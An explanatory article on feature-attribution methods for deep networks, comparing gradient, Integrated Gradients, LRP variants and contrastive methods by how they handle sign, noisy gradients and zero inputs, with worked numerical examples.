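# Judging attribution methods for deep networks by sign, gradient noise and behaviour at zero input

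## What do attribution methods compute, and which three properties are they asked to have?

An attribution method gives each input feature of a neural network a score for its contribution to one prediction. A feature is a single number that goes into the network, such as the brightness of a pixel or the wind speed in one cell of a weather map. Arranged in the shape of the input, the scores form a heatmap, usually with red where a feature pushed the output up and blue where it pushed the output down. Attribution methods belong to explainable artificial intelligence, the field that tries to work out how a trained model arrives at its outputs.

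One use of attribution methods is to catch models that give right answers for bad reasons. *Explaining the Decisions of Convolutional and Recurrent Neural Networks*, by Samek, Arras and colleagues, describes a competition-winning classifier that identified pictures of horses by a copyright tag. Scientists also use these methods. For example, a climate researcher whose network counts storm systems on a map wants to know whether the count depends on the storms or on something else in the picture. But the methods often disagree. Mamalakis, Barnes and Ebert-Uphoff (2022), in *Investigating the fidelity of explainable artificial intelligence methods*, applied twelve of them to the same predictions, and the heatmaps differed even on which features supported the prediction and which opposed it.

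### Contribution and sensitivity

Much of the confusion comes from two different questions that people put to a model. Ancona, Ceolini and colleagues (2017), in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*, separate them with an investment example. Suppose that the capital after ten years is

C = 1.05·x₁ + 10·x₂

where x₁ and x₂ are the sums put into two investments. Someone puts $100,000 into the first and $1,000 into the second, and ends up with $115,000. Where should the next dollar go? Into the second investment, which returns ten dollars for each one, against 1.05 for the first. Where did the $115,000 come from? Mostly from the first investment, which supplied $105,000 of it.

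A sensitivity measures how fast the output changes when a feature changes slightly. It is the partial derivative of the output with respect to that feature, and the list of all these derivatives is the gradient. An attribution is a signed share of the output itself. For any linear function f(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, the sensitivity to feature i is the weight wᵢ and the feature's attribution is wᵢxᵢ, while the constant b is not assigned to any feature. Mamalakis and colleagues point out that an attribution has the units of the output, while a sensitivity has units of output per unit of input.

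A linear model has the same sensitivities for every input, so they cannot explain why a particular input got its result. *Methods for Interpreting and Understanding Deep Neural Networks* (Montavon, Samek and Müller, 2017) illustrates this with a network that detects cars. Sensitivity analysis identifies what would make the image more or less of a car, but the user probably wanted to know what makes it a car at all. Both questions are sensible, but the vocabulary does not help distinguish them. Ancona and colleagues call both answers attributions, one local and one global, while other authors call both sensitivity maps.

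### Logits, baselines and completeness

A neural network consists of layers of units called neurons. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by weights, sums the products, adds a constant called the bias and passes the total through an activation function. A common activation function is ReLU(z) = max(0, z), which leaves positive totals unchanged and sets negative ones to zero. In a classifier, the last layer produces one score per class, called a logit. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials.

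The output to be explained can be either the logit or the probability of a class. Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods described below, starts from the logit. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) defines attribution for a function whose values lie between 0 and 1, as probabilities do. The choice can change the heatmap, because the probability of one class also depends on the logits of the other classes. Methods can therefore be compared fairly only if they explain the same output.

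A feature's contribution also has to be measured against something. Sundararajan and colleagues base this on how people assign blame, by comparing what happened with what would have happened without the cause. A pixel can't simply be removed from a trained network's input, so the analyst picks a baseline, a reference input that stands for absence, such as an all-black image or, for text, a vector of zeros. This is an imperfect substitute for removal. Ancona and colleagues note that the baseline has to be an ordinary input, so a missing feature can't be distinguished from one that happens to have the baseline value.

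With a baseline x′ in place, one can check the bookkeeping. A method satisfies completeness if its scores add up to the change in output between the baseline and the input:

R₁ + R₂ + … = f(x) − f(x′)

Here Rᵢ is the score of feature i. Writers on LRP call the property conservation and usually put only f(x) on the right-hand side. The two versions are the same when the output at the baseline is zero.

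Completeness fixes the sum of the attributions but not how it is divided among the features. *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation* (Bach, Binder and colleagues, 2015), which introduced LRP, shows this with a deliberately bad rule for a linear classifier. The rule divides the output among the features in proportion to the absolute value of each term. The attributions sum to the output, but they all have the same sign as the prediction, even when some features are evidence against it.

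### A network small enough to check by hand

The following network has two inputs, two hidden neurons and no biases:

h₁ = ReLU(x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = ReLU(2·x₂)

f = 3·h₁ − 2·h₂

At the input x = (1, 1), both hidden neurons have the value 2, so f = 6 − 4 = 2. Both ReLUs pass their totals through unchanged, so near this point the network equals the linear function 3(x₁ + x₂) − 4x₂ = 3x₁ − x₂, whose gradient is (3, −1). Multiplying each derivative by its input gives (3, −1) again, which sums to 2, as completeness requires with an all-zero baseline.

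The two lists agree only because both inputs are 1. At (2, 1) the gradient is still (3, −1), but the contributions are (6, −1) and the output is 5.

We can check that the contributions at (1, 1) are (3, −1) by starting from the baseline (0, 0), where f = 0, and changing the inputs to 1 one at a time. If x₁ changes first, the output rises from 0 to 3, then falls to 2 when x₂ changes. If x₂ changes first, the output falls from 0 to −1, then rises to 2 when x₁ changes. In either order, x₁ adds 3 and x₂ subtracts 1. In large networks, the effect of one feature usually depends on which others are already present, in which case there is no single correct way to divide the output among the features.

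Two details of the example matter for judging methods. First, x₁ affects the output only through h₁, while x₂ adds 3 through h₁ and subtracts 4 through h₂, for a net score of −1. Second, the scores depend on the baseline. If the baseline is (0, 1) instead of (0, 0), x₂ has not changed and scores 0, x₁ scores 3, and the total is the change in output, 2 − (−1) = 3.

### Methods built on the gradient

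The simplest method is the gradient itself:

Rᵢ = ∂f/∂xᵢ

Gradient attribution takes one backward pass through the network, an operation every training library provides. Some versions take the absolute value or the square of each derivative, which discards the sign.

SmoothGrad averages the gradients at many slightly disturbed copies of the input:

Rᵢ = (1/n) · Σₖ ∂f/∂xᵢ, with the k-th derivative taken at x + eₖ

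where each eₖ is a fresh sample of random noise. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, found that noise of 10 to 20 per cent of the range of pixel values gave the best-looking maps on a large image classifier, and that more than 50 samples changed little. An average of sensitivities is still a sensitivity. Strictly speaking, neither of these two methods yields an attribution, and they appear in comparisons of attribution methods because so many people use them.

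Input×Gradient multiplies the gradient by the input:

Rᵢ = xᵢ · ∂f/∂xᵢ

According to Ancona and colleagues, gradient × input was first proposed as a way to get sharper pictures. That is a weak argument for it, because a hard edge in the photograph can produce an edge in the heatmap even when the gradient has none, as Smilkov and colleagues warn. A better argument is that for a linear function, each product is exactly that input's contribution to the output. Montavon and colleagues explain that in any ReLU network without biases, the products still add up to f(x), because multiplying the input by a positive number multiplies the output by the same number.

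Biases can make the Input×Gradient scores sum to something other than the output. For example, the single neuron f(x) = ReLU(x − 1) has an output of 2 and a gradient of 1 at x = 3, so Input×Gradient gives its only feature a score of 3, which is more than the output.

Integrated Gradients (IG), the method that Sundararajan and colleagues proposed, repairs the sum. It averages the gradient along the straight line from the baseline to the input and multiplies the average by the distance travelled:

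Rᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) · ∫₀¹ ∂f(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

For the single neuron with baseline 0, the gradient is 0 over the first third of the line and 1 over the rest. The average is 2/3, and 2/3 times 3 is 2, the correct total. On the two-input network, the gradient is (3, −1) all the way from (0, 0) to (1, 1), so IG gives the same answer as Input×Gradient. In practice, IG approximates the integral with a sum over points on the line, which takes 20 to 300 gradient computations per explanation according to "Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks".

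### Layer-wise relevance propagation

LRP treats the output score as the relevance of the output neuron and passes it back one layer at a time. At each layer, it divides each neuron's relevance among the neurons that fed into it, until all the relevance has reached the input. Montavon and colleagues compare this to an electric current that enters a circuit at one end and divides at every junction without loss.

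The members of the family differ in their sharing rule. Here zᵢⱼ = xᵢwᵢⱼ is neuron i's contribution to the total of neuron j in the layer above, and bⱼ is the bias of neuron j. Sums over j include all the neurons that i feeds, and sums over k include all the neurons that feed j.

| Rule | Relevance of neuron i | How a neuron shares its relevance |
|---|---|---|
| z (also called LRP-0) | Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ / (Σₖ zₖⱼ + bⱼ) · Rⱼ | In proportion to each input's amount, sign included |
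| ε | As the z rule, with a small ε moving the denominator away from zero | As the z rule, but part of the relevance drains away |
| α1β0 | Rᵢ = Σⱼ zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺ · Rⱼ, where z⁺ is z if positive and 0 otherwise | Only among the inputs that pushed the total up |
| flat | Rᵢ = Σⱼ Rⱼ / nⱼ, where nⱼ is the number of neurons feeding j | Equally, whatever the inputs were |

The ε rule exists because the total in the denominator of the z rule can approach zero, which makes the scores grow without limit. The name α1β0 comes from a more general rule of Bach and colleagues that weights positive amounts by α and negative amounts by β. Setting α = 1 and β = 0 drops the negative amounts.

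Composite LRP uses different rules in different layers. Mamalakis and colleagues apply the z rule to the fully connected layers near the output, where every neuron feeds every neuron of the next layer, and α1β0 to the convolutional layers below, where each neuron receives only a small patch. They credit the idea to Kohlbrenner and colleagues, who proposed it in 2020 as best practice for deep convolutional networks. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020), a benchmark built on questions about pictures of simple objects, includes a variant with the ε rule in the last three layers and α1β0 in the rest. Another variant, composite LRP with a flat rule, adds equal sharing in the lowest layer or layers, which makes the heatmap coarser.

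Choosing the rules is still partly a matter of trial and error. Samek and colleagues justify most of them theoretically, but advise anyone with a good measure of quality for the task to try several combinations and keep the best. Recent results also suggest that rules need testing. *Graph neural network explanations reveal a topological signature of disease-associated hubs* (2026) reports results for graph networks trained on artificial data with a planted signal. When the signal had a clear structure, the ε rule and the γ rule, which emphasises positive weights but keeps the negative ones, placed 93 to 98 per cent of the relevance on the right nodes. The αβ rules did worse. When the signal was very sparse, no rule placed more than about 23 per cent on the right nodes.

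### When LRP and Input×Gradient are the same method

On the two-input network, the z rule gives the same scores as Input×Gradient, 3 for x₁ and −1 for x₂. The output neuron has relevance 2, and its inputs were 6 from h₁ and −4 from h₂, which total 2. So h₁ receives 6/2 · 2 = 6 and h₂ receives −4/2 · 2 = −4. The two inputs of h₁ were equal, so x₁ and x₂ each get 3 from it. Since x₂ is the only input of h₂, it also gets all of the −4, and its final score is 3 − 4 = −1.

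Ancona and colleagues prove that this always happens when every activation function in the network is a ReLU, a result they credit to two earlier papers from 2016. They rewrite LRP as backpropagation with one change: at each neuron, LRP multiplies by the ratio of the neuron's output to its total before activation, instead of by the derivative of the activation function. For a ReLU, both the ratio and the derivative are 1 if the total is positive and 0 if it is negative. With other activation functions, they can differ. The sigmoid, for example, is 0.5 at zero, so the ratio becomes very large for totals near zero, and the researchers found that LRP then failed to give meaningful scores.

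The proof requires the bias to stay in the denominator, where it receives its own share of the relevance, and the stabilising term ε to be negligible. For the neuron ReLU(x − 1) at x = 3, keeping the bias in the denominator gives x a score of 3/(3 − 1) · 2 = 3, which matches Input×Gradient, and gives the bias the remaining −1. If the bias is left out, x receives 3/3 · 2 = 2, so the scores are complete but do not equal Input×Gradient. With the bias included and ε = 0.5, x receives 3/2.5 · 2 = 2.4, which matches neither Input×Gradient nor the neuron's output of 2.

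The match also depends on two choices in how the methods are set up. Both computations must start from the same number, so a gradient of the softmax probability will not match an LRP run from the logit. They must also treat pooling layers the same way. Max-pooling keeps only the largest of a group of values, and its gradient goes entirely to that value. The original LRP paper assigns relevance in the same way, but the proportional sharing that Montavon and colleagues recommend for these layers breaks the match.

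### Four further methods

Deep Taylor decomposition treats the relevance of each neuron as a function of the layer below and expands it to first order around a nearby point where that relevance is zero. In ReLU networks this gives the α1β0 rule, at least if the biases are zero or negative, as Montavon and colleagues assume in deriving it. A comparison on ReLU networks that lists Deep Taylor beside α1β0, and LRP-z beside Input×Gradient, therefore counts equivalent methods as separate ones.

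PatternNet assumes that an input mixes a task-relevant signal with an irrelevant distractor. It estimates the signal's direction at each neuron from the training data, then projects the signal back to the input. The result is an estimate of the signal in the input, not a sensitivity or a contribution. PatternAttribution uses the same direction estimates but multiplies them by the network's weights during the backward pass to compute contributions.

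Deep SHAP approximates Shapley values, which come from game theory and give each player the average of what they add to every possible team of the others. For the two-input network, averaging over the two orders tried above again gives (3, −1). An image has too many combinations to compute this directly, so Deep SHAP computes the values for small parts of the network and passes them backwards.

### The three properties

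Real networks, unlike networks with two inputs, usually have no known correct explanation to compare a heatmap with, so for a long time people judged heatmaps by eye. Smilkov and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked a ground truth, so they looked at 200 images and checked whether the highlights fell on the object. Mamalakis and colleagues object that an explanation can make perfect physical sense to a scientist without reflecting what the network does, and that scientists differ on what makes physical sense. Judging by eye also favours methods whose pictures match expectations over methods that may better reflect how the network works.

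A heatmap can look wrong either because the network learned something foolish or because the method misrepresented a sensible network. Sundararajan and colleagues write that they could think of no empirical test for distinguishing these cases, so they stated in advance what properties a good method must have. Such properties are attractive because one can often test them against the method's formula, or on a made-up case, without knowing the right heatmap for any real image.

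In 2022, Mamalakis and colleagues, who work on weather and climate data, grouped three such properties while testing methods on artificial images with a known answer. They were interested in convolutional networks for the earth sciences and worried that researchers there were overlooking known defects in the methods.

The first property concerns sign. A method should give positive scores to features that raised the output and negative scores to features that lowered it. In the two-input network, a method that gives x₂ a positive score does not have this property.

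The second property is robustness to gradient shattering. In deep networks, the gradients at two nearly identical inputs can be so weakly related that a map of the gradients resembles white noise. An attribution method should still give a readable result in that case.

The third property concerns features whose value is zero. Such features can still matter a great deal to a prediction, as a temperature of 0 °C can to a forecast, so a method should at least be able to give them a nonzero score. Mamalakis and colleagues call a method "ignorant to zero input" if its formula makes this impossible. Input×Gradient is the simplest example, because it multiplies the gradient by the input and therefore always gives a zero-valued feature a score of zero.

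## Can a method tell evidence for a prediction from evidence against it?

The sign property matters most when some features raised the output and others lowered it. Mamalakis and colleagues trained a network to judge whether circular or square frames cover more of a picture. When the network correctly answers "square", any circular frames in the picture reduce its confidence in that answer, but a heatmap that shows every frame in red doesn't distinguish them from the square frames.

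### A sign depends on the output and the baseline

A feature can raise one output and lower another. Square frames raise the score for "square" and lower the score for "circular", so the same pixels should be red in one heatmap and blue in the other. Some researchers make this comparison explicit by explaining the difference between two logits. *TRACE* (2026), which covers models that answer questions about sound recordings, computes Shapley values for the "yes" logit minus the "no" logit. A positive score means that a stretch of the recording pushed the model towards "yes", whether or not "yes" was correct.

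The baseline can flip a sign too. Take the two-input network again:

f = 3·ReLU(x₁ + x₂) − 2·ReLU(2·x₂)

At the input (1, 1), the contributions are (3, −1) with baseline (0, 0) and (3, +1) with baseline (0, 2), where f = −2. The second pair sums to the change in output, 4. A larger x₂ still lowers the output, but x₂ is smaller in the input than in this baseline, so it now counts in favour. The heatmap for the picture of frames is likewise correct only when the baseline is a blank image.

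### Why LRP-α1β0 gives every feature the same sign

Under the α1β0 rule, the share of neuron j's relevance that goes to neuron i is zᵢⱼ⁺ / Σₖ zₖⱼ⁺. Neither the numerator nor the denominator can be negative, so no share is negative. Propagation starts from the output score. If that score is positive, every neuron in the layer below receives a sum of terms that are zero or positive, and the same holds for each layer down to the input. If the score is negative, every feature ends up with a negative score or zero. Mamalakis and colleagues give this proof in a footnote. It assumes nothing about the weights or the data, so it still holds however well the network is trained.

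On the example network, f = 2 at (1, 1), and the output neuron receives 6 from h₁ and −4 from h₂. The α1β0 rule ignores the −4 and assigns all the relevance, 2, to h₁, which splits it equally between its two inputs, giving (1, 1). Composite LRP, with the z rule at the output and α1β0 below, gives (3, −1) here, the same as the z rule alone.

Now suppose the output is the opposing score, −f. Its value is −2, and the output neuron receives −6 from h₁ and 4 from h₂. The α1β0 rule sends the whole −2 to h₂ and from there to x₂.

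| Method | Explaining f | Explaining −f |
|---|---|---|
| Correct contributions | (3, −1) | (−3, 1) |
| α1β0 | (1, 1) | (0, −2) |
| Composite LRP | (3, −1) | (−3, 1) |

The α1β0 result for −f is worse than a missing sign, because the rule assigns zero attribution to the feature that lowered −f and all the negative attribution to the feature that raised it.

Composite LRP does well here partly because the lower layer has no negative weights. For a single neuron ReLU(2x₁ − x₂) at (1, 1), the z rule gives (2, −1) and α1β0 gives (1, 0). If such a neuron is in a convolutional layer, composite LRP also loses the negative part. It keeps the opposing signs when neurons in the upper layers conflict, but not when the inputs to a lower-layer neuron do. Keeping the signs in the upper layers was enough for the frames task, where composite LRP came closest to the correct heatmap and α1β0 was furthest from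 it.

Deep Taylor decomposition, which matches α1β0 on ReLU networks, is undefined for negative outputs. *Explaining NonLinear Classification Decisions with Deep Taylor Decomposition* (2015) calls a heatmap consistent if its scores sum to the output and none of them is below zero, so no consistent heatmap exists for an output of, for example, −2. When Mamalakis and colleagues asked why their network had rejected a class whose logit was negative, Deep Taylor returned nothing, and α1β0 returned negative scores for all the frames. Requiring non-negative scores is reasonable if the output measures how much of an object the network has detected, with zero meaning none, but a logit has no such natural zero.

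An attribution method can produce negative scores and still get the sign wrong. PatternAttribution, for example, can produce both signs, but in the frames task it gave positive scores to frames that counted against the answer. *AtomEx* (2026) reports a related weakness in Integrated Gradients. The paper explains image classifiers with scorecards, in which groups of image elements add or subtract points for a class. One check compared the attributions inside each group with those inside a control region of the same shape elsewhere in the image. For groups that add points, Integrated Gradients favoured the group in 60 per cent of cases for beagles and 69 per cent for school buses. For groups that subtract points, it did so in 47 to 54 per cent of cases, which is about chance.

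### Why a heatmap can stop depending on the class

A heatmap in one colour would still be useful if it showed which features mattered for the chosen class, but α1β0 heatmaps may not show even this. In *When Explanations Lie*, Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2020) used the rule to explain the scores that VGG-16, a large image classifier, gave to "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" on the same picture, and the two heatmaps were almost identical.

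Their explanation starts from the fact that each layer's shares form a matrix, which turns the relevance of one layer into the relevance of the layer below. The whole heatmap is then a product:

R = Z₁⁺ · Z₂⁺ · … · Zₙ⁺ · v

where Zₗ⁺ holds the shares of layer l, and v holds the score of the chosen class and zeros for the others. None of the matrices has a negative entry.

For example, suppose every layer has two neurons, A and B. In each layer, A passes 80 per cent of its relevance to the A below and 20 per cent to the B below, while B passes 30 per cent to A and 70 per cent to B. After one layer, a unit of relevance that starts at A is divided (0.8, 0.2) between A and B, and a unit that starts at B is divided (0.3, 0.7). After two layers the divisions are (0.7, 0.3) and (0.45, 0.55). After ten layers both are within about 0.001 of (0.6, 0.4), so it is nearly impossible to tell where the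 relevance started.

Sixt and colleagues prove more generally that a product of non-negative matrices approaches a matrix of rank one, provided that the matrices converge to a limit in which no column is zero and no two columns are at right angles. In a rank-one matrix, every column is a multiple of one vector c, so the matrix can be written as c·γᵀ. Multiplying it by any vector v gives c times the number γᵀv. The choice of class can therefore change the scale of the heatmap or reverse all its signs, but it can't change the pattern. Heatmaps are usually rescaled for display, which also removes the difference in scale.

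The columns of the first matrix span a cone. Each further multiplication produces non-negative mixtures of those columns, which stay inside the cone, and the cone narrows until it is close to a single line. The z rule avoids this narrowing because its shares can be negative or greater than 1. In the example network, the output neuron's shares are 3 for h₁ and −2 for h₂. Such shares can make differences between two starting points grow down through the layers.

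The theorem concerns infinitely many layers, so it can't say how far the process gets in a real network. Sixt and colleagues measured this on a six-layer network, on VGG-16 and on ResNet-50, a deeper network with connections that skip layers. They used 200 images and three tests:

- They compared the heatmap for the correct class with the heatmap for a random class, using a similarity index that equals 1 for identical images. The converging methods scored very close to 1, and the others between 0.4 and 0.8.
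- They replaced the trained weights with random ones, starting from the last layer. Some methods' heatmaps hardly changed.
- They started two random sets of relevance scores in an upper layer, propagated both downwards and measured whether the results pointed in the same direction. A cosine similarity of 1 means that they do. For α1β0, the median on the six-layer network was above 0.999999.

Deep Taylor, α1β0, PatternNet and PatternAttribution all failed, converging with cosine similarities of at least 0.99. So did Guided Backpropagation, an older method that zeroes negative gradients during the backward pass, though for a somewhat different reason. The case against PatternAttribution is weaker than the case against α1β0 because it rests on measurements with one set of patterns rather than a proof. The z rule didn't converge. Integrated Gradients and SmoothGrad, which average ordinary gradients,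 don't converge either.

The α2β1 rule also converged, even though it produces some negative relevance. It doubles the positive shares and subtracts the negative ones, so its heatmaps contain both red and blue areas. With large enough values of α and β, the convergence stopped and the heatmaps became noisy. The presence of both colours therefore doesn't prove that a heatmap depends on the class.

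Among the methods that use their own propagation rules instead of the gradient, only DeepLIFT passed. It explains the difference between each neuron's value at the input and its value at a reference input. It tracks positive and negative relevance separately, but a negative weight moves relevance from one to the other. To test whether this mixing was why DeepLIFT passed, Sixt and colleagues removed it. Positive and negative relevance then went through separate chains of matrices, and the altered DeepLIFT converged like the methods that had failed.

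Gu, Yang and Tresp (2018), in *Understanding Individual Decisions of CNNs via Contrastive Backpropagation*, had already found that LRP heatmaps for an image's three most likely classes were nearly the same, and that a heatmap for ten other randomly chosen classes was similar too. They attributed this to the pattern of active neurons, which the image fixes and which determines where relevance can flow, whatever the class. Sixt and colleagues reject this explanation, and their measurements support them, because ordinary gradients flow through the same active neurons and still produce heatmaps that change with the class.

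The problem was easy to miss because the standard image datasets mostly show one object per picture. A heatmap that highlights the object looks right for the correct class, and few people check the heatmap for a wrong class. Sixt and colleagues add that the problem may matter less in some uses, such as brain scans for Alzheimer's disease, where local details may be enough to predict the disease and the scan may contain little conflicting evidence.

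### What the remedies cost

Composite LRP needs no extra computation, but it helps only in the layers that use the z-rule. In VGG-16, these are the several fully connected layers at the top, and the relevance they pass down still depends on the chosen class. The convolutional layers below use α1β0, and convergence begins again there. According to Sixt and colleagues, the upper layers can then strengthen or weaken whole regions of the heatmap, but they can't pick out different details within a region. ResNet-50 has only one fully connected layer, after a step that averages over the whole image, and composite LRP didn't solve the problem there.

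Contrastive LRP, which Gu and colleagues introduced, subtracts a second heatmap that stands for everything except the chosen class:

R = max(0, R_class − R_rest)

The second heatmap comes from either spreading the class's score evenly over all the other classes or reversing the signs of the class's weights in the last layer. In both cases the same total score goes back through the network. On the example network, reversing those weights makes h₂ the only positive contributor, so R_rest is (0, 2). Subtracting it from the α1β0 result gives (1, 1) − (0, 2) = (1, −1), which has the correct signs.

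The scores in that difference sum to 0 instead of 2, because the two heatmaps have the same total. The maximum then turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), which deletes the negative evidence that the subtraction had recovered. The method also needs a second backward pass.

Contrastive LRP separated a zebra from an elephant in the same photograph, where plain LRP highlighted both animals for both classes. Gu and colleagues also covered the highest-scoring spot in each image with a small patch of average pixel values and measured how far the class's activation fell. On VGG-16, the average drop was 0.371 for LRP and 0.384 and 0.391 for the two contrastive versions. Guided Backpropagation produced a larger drop, 0.448, though its heatmaps barely depend on the class. A method can therefore do well on this test by finding the main object, even if it separates classes poorly. Gu and colleagues concede that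 heatmaps for similar classes remain similar, and Sixt and colleagues found that the subtraction in contrastive LRP leaves the underlying convergence in place.

Relative Attributing Propagation (RAP) changes what a negative score means. Nam, Gur and colleagues (2019), in *Relative Attributing Propagation*, observed that under α2β1 the same parts of an object often receive large positive and large negative relevance. When the two cancel, the heatmap becomes a patchwork of red and blue. RAP instead ranks neurons by the size of their contribution and ignores its direction. It works in three steps:

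1. It takes the absolute value of each contribution to the output and rescales them so that they sum to the output score.
2. It passes this relevance down, giving shares to both the positive and the negative contributors. This hands out more relevance than there was to begin with.
3. It subtracts the excess equally from all active neurons, which leaves the least influential ones with negative scores.

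The resulting heatmaps are clean, with the object in red and the background in blue. But blue now means "had little influence", not "counted against the prediction". In the example network, the first step turns 6 and −4 into 1.2 and 0.8, so h₂ gets positive relevance even though it lowered the output. If the inputs can't be negative, the final scores are 0.6 for x₁ and 1.4 for x₂, so the feature that lowered the output gets the larger score.

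Nam and colleagues report large gains for RAP over earlier methods, measured partly by how well the red area matches the object. That is a fair test for someone who wants to find the object, but it doesn't test for the sign property, which RAP gives up by design.

*Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients* (2025) examines GNNExplainer, a method for networks that process graphs. GNNExplainer gives a score of zero to connections that count against the prediction, so they look the same as irrelevant ones. For networks with two classes, a simpler remedy is to run GNNExplainer again for the opposite class, which recovers these connections because evidence against one class is evidence for the other. That reasoning does not hold with more than two classes.

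### How the choice between logit and probability can flip a sign

Even a perfect method can give a feature a positive score for a class's logit and a negative score for the same class's probability. *Why Not Other Classes?* (Wang and Wang, 2022) uses a linear classifier to show how little can be learned from a single logit. Adding the same amount to one feature's weight for every class shifts all the logits equally, so softmax produces the same probabilities. But the feature's contribution to each logit changes, and a large enough addition will turn it from negative to positive.

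Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, state when the two signs disagree. Suppose that a feature adds a to the logit of its class and bₛ to the logit of each rival class s. It is a "weak positive contributor" if a is positive but

eᵃ < Σₛ wₛ · e^(bₛ)

where wₛ is rival s's share of the rivals' total probability when the feature is absent. Their theorem is that such a feature lowers the probability of the class.

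The proof uses odds, the probability of the class divided by the combined probability of its rivals. Under softmax, the odds equal the exponential of the class's logit divided by the sum of the exponentials of its rivals' logits. Adding the feature multiplies the numerator by eᵃ and the denominator by Σₛ wₛ · e^(bₛ). If the second factor is larger, the odds fall, and so does the probability.

For example, if two classes have equal logits, each has a probability of 0.50. If a feature then adds 1 to the first class's logit and 3 to the second's, the odds of the first class fall from 1 to e¹/e³, or about 0.135, and its probability falls to 0.12. The feature contributes +1 to the first class's logit and −0.38 to its probability, and both numbers are correct.

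Because of the weights wₛ, only strong rivals matter. Suppose that the first class again has a probability of 0.50, one rival has 0.499 and another has 0.001. The feature adds 1 to the first class, nothing to the strong rival and 3 to the weak one. The probability of the first class rises to about 0.72, even though the feature adds more to the weak rival.

*ECSEL* (2026) derives the corresponding rule for small changes. Increasing a feature slightly raises a class's probability only if the feature's effect on that class's logit exceeds its average effect on all the logits, weighted by the class probabilities. The rule for whole features uses exponentials instead, so a large increase in another class's logit counts for more than it would in a plain average.

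This explains why blue patches often appear on the object that the network has recognised. They may come from a poor method, but they may also mark parts that the object shares with a rival class. In one of Wang and Wang's pictures, the classifier's output was split between two seabirds, a northern fulmar and a black-footed albatross. Most of the bird was evidence for both classes, but stronger evidence for the fulmar.

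Wang and Wang propose subtracting the rivals' attributions, weighted by the rivals' probabilities:

contrastive score for class t = Rᵢ(t) − Σₛ αₛ · Rᵢ(s)

where αₛ is rival s's share of the rivals' total probability, this time with the feature present. For gradient methods, they prove that this gives the same heatmap, up to scale, as starting from the softmax probability instead of the logit. The remedy therefore needs only one backward pass. It doesn't rescue α1β0, however. A probability is always positive, so by the proof above every feature would get a positive score or zero.

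They tested the idea on photographs of 200 bird species with GradCAM, which builds a coarse heatmap from the last convolutional layer. In each photograph, they blurred everything except the regions with positive scores for the network's second-choice class. Before blurring, that class had a probability of 0.290 relative to the first choice. Blurring raised it to 0.406 with heatmaps made from logits and to 0.776 with heatmaps made from probabilities. Eriksson, Israelsson and Kallhauge (2025), in *Reproducibility review of "Why Not Other Classes?"*, repeated the experiment and got 0.461 and 0.759, from a starting value of 0.288. However, they couldn't reproduce the look of the original heatmaps, and theirs had much larger negative areas.

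The logit is sometimes the better choice. Wang and Wang themselves report that explanations of the logit locate the object better, while explanations of the probability better show what separates the classes. When a network predicts a single quantity such as a temperature, there are no competing classes, so there is no such choice to make.

Researchers disagree somewhat about how the number of classes affects the importance of this choice. Wang and Wang argue that a single logit leaves out more information as the number of classes grows. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024), which tests methods on networks with a planted trigger, found that the difference between the two kinds of explanation shrinks when there are many classes. The number of plausible rivals probably matters more than the total number. Two hundred bird species include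 many lookalikes, whereas a planted trigger is meant to point to one class.

### When it is reasonable to discard the sign

Taking absolute values makes sense for finding which features the network uses, regardless of sign. Cai and colleagues rank features by absolute value when they want to remove everything relevant from an image, because strongly negative features also carry information about the class. In their handwritten digits, for example, the negative pixels of a 9 can form a legible 4.

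Ignoring the sign can also make sense when averaging scores over many inputs. A feature that adds 2 in half the cases and subtracts 2 in the other half has an average score of zero, although it matters every time. *Contrastive Concept Importance* (2026) divides the difference between two logits among visual concepts, and it therefore defines both a signed and an absolute average of the resulting scores. The signed average shows which class a concept tends to favour, and the absolute average shows how much the concept matters.

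A plain gradient measures how sensitive the class score is to a pixel's value, so a negative gradient doesn't mean the pixel is evidence against the class. For example, a dark object on a light background can produce negative gradients over its whole area.

In all these cases it is safer to compute signed scores first and take absolute values at the end. On the example network, this turns (3, −1) into (3, 1), which correctly shows that x₁ mattered three times as much as x₂. Discarding negative amounts while propagating scores back through the network, as α1β0 does, gives (1, 1), and no later step can recover the difference. Someone who wants to know why a network was unsure, or what would have made it choose differently, needs the signs, which absolute values remove.

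## Why are the gradients of deep networks noisy, and which methods withstand it?

Heatmaps of raw gradients from deep image classifiers often look like television static. Mamalakis and colleagues call this gradient shattering, a term from *The Shattered Gradients Problem* (Balduzzi, Frean and colleagues, 2017), a paper about why very deep networks are hard to train.

### How gradients at different inputs lose their correlation

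Balduzzi and colleagues began with a network simple enough to plot. It takes one number and returns one number, with 200 ReLU neurons in each hidden layer. Its weights are random because the analysis concerns untrained networks. The researchers computed the derivative of the output at 256 evenly spaced inputs between −2 and 2.

With one hidden layer, the derivative at x is a sum of random weights, one for each neuron that is active there:

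f′(x) = Σᵢ wᵢ, over the neurons i whose threshold lies below x

As x increases, neurons switch on one at a time, and each adds its weight to the derivative, which therefore changes in small random steps. This is brown noise, in which nearby values are similar. With 24 layers, the derivative looked like white noise, in which each value is unrelated to the next.

The gradients at two inputs become less correlated with depth because the inputs share a smaller fraction of their active paths. A path runs through one neuron in each layer and, if all its neurons are active, adds the product of its weights to the derivative. Different paths have uncorrelated products, so only the paths active at both inputs contribute to the correlation between their gradients. Balduzzi and colleagues assume that each input activates half of the neurons in every layer and that any two inputs both activate a quarter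 of them. Half of the neurons active at one input are then also active at the other. Over L layers, the two inputs share 1/2^L of their active paths, so the correlation between their gradients is 1/2^L.

Residual networks have skip connections, which carry a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. The skip connection carries the same thing whichever neurons are active. Each layer multiplies the variance of the gradient by 1 + 1 and the covariance of two gradients by 1 + ½, so the correlation after L layers is (3/4)^L, which still shrinks exponentially with depth.

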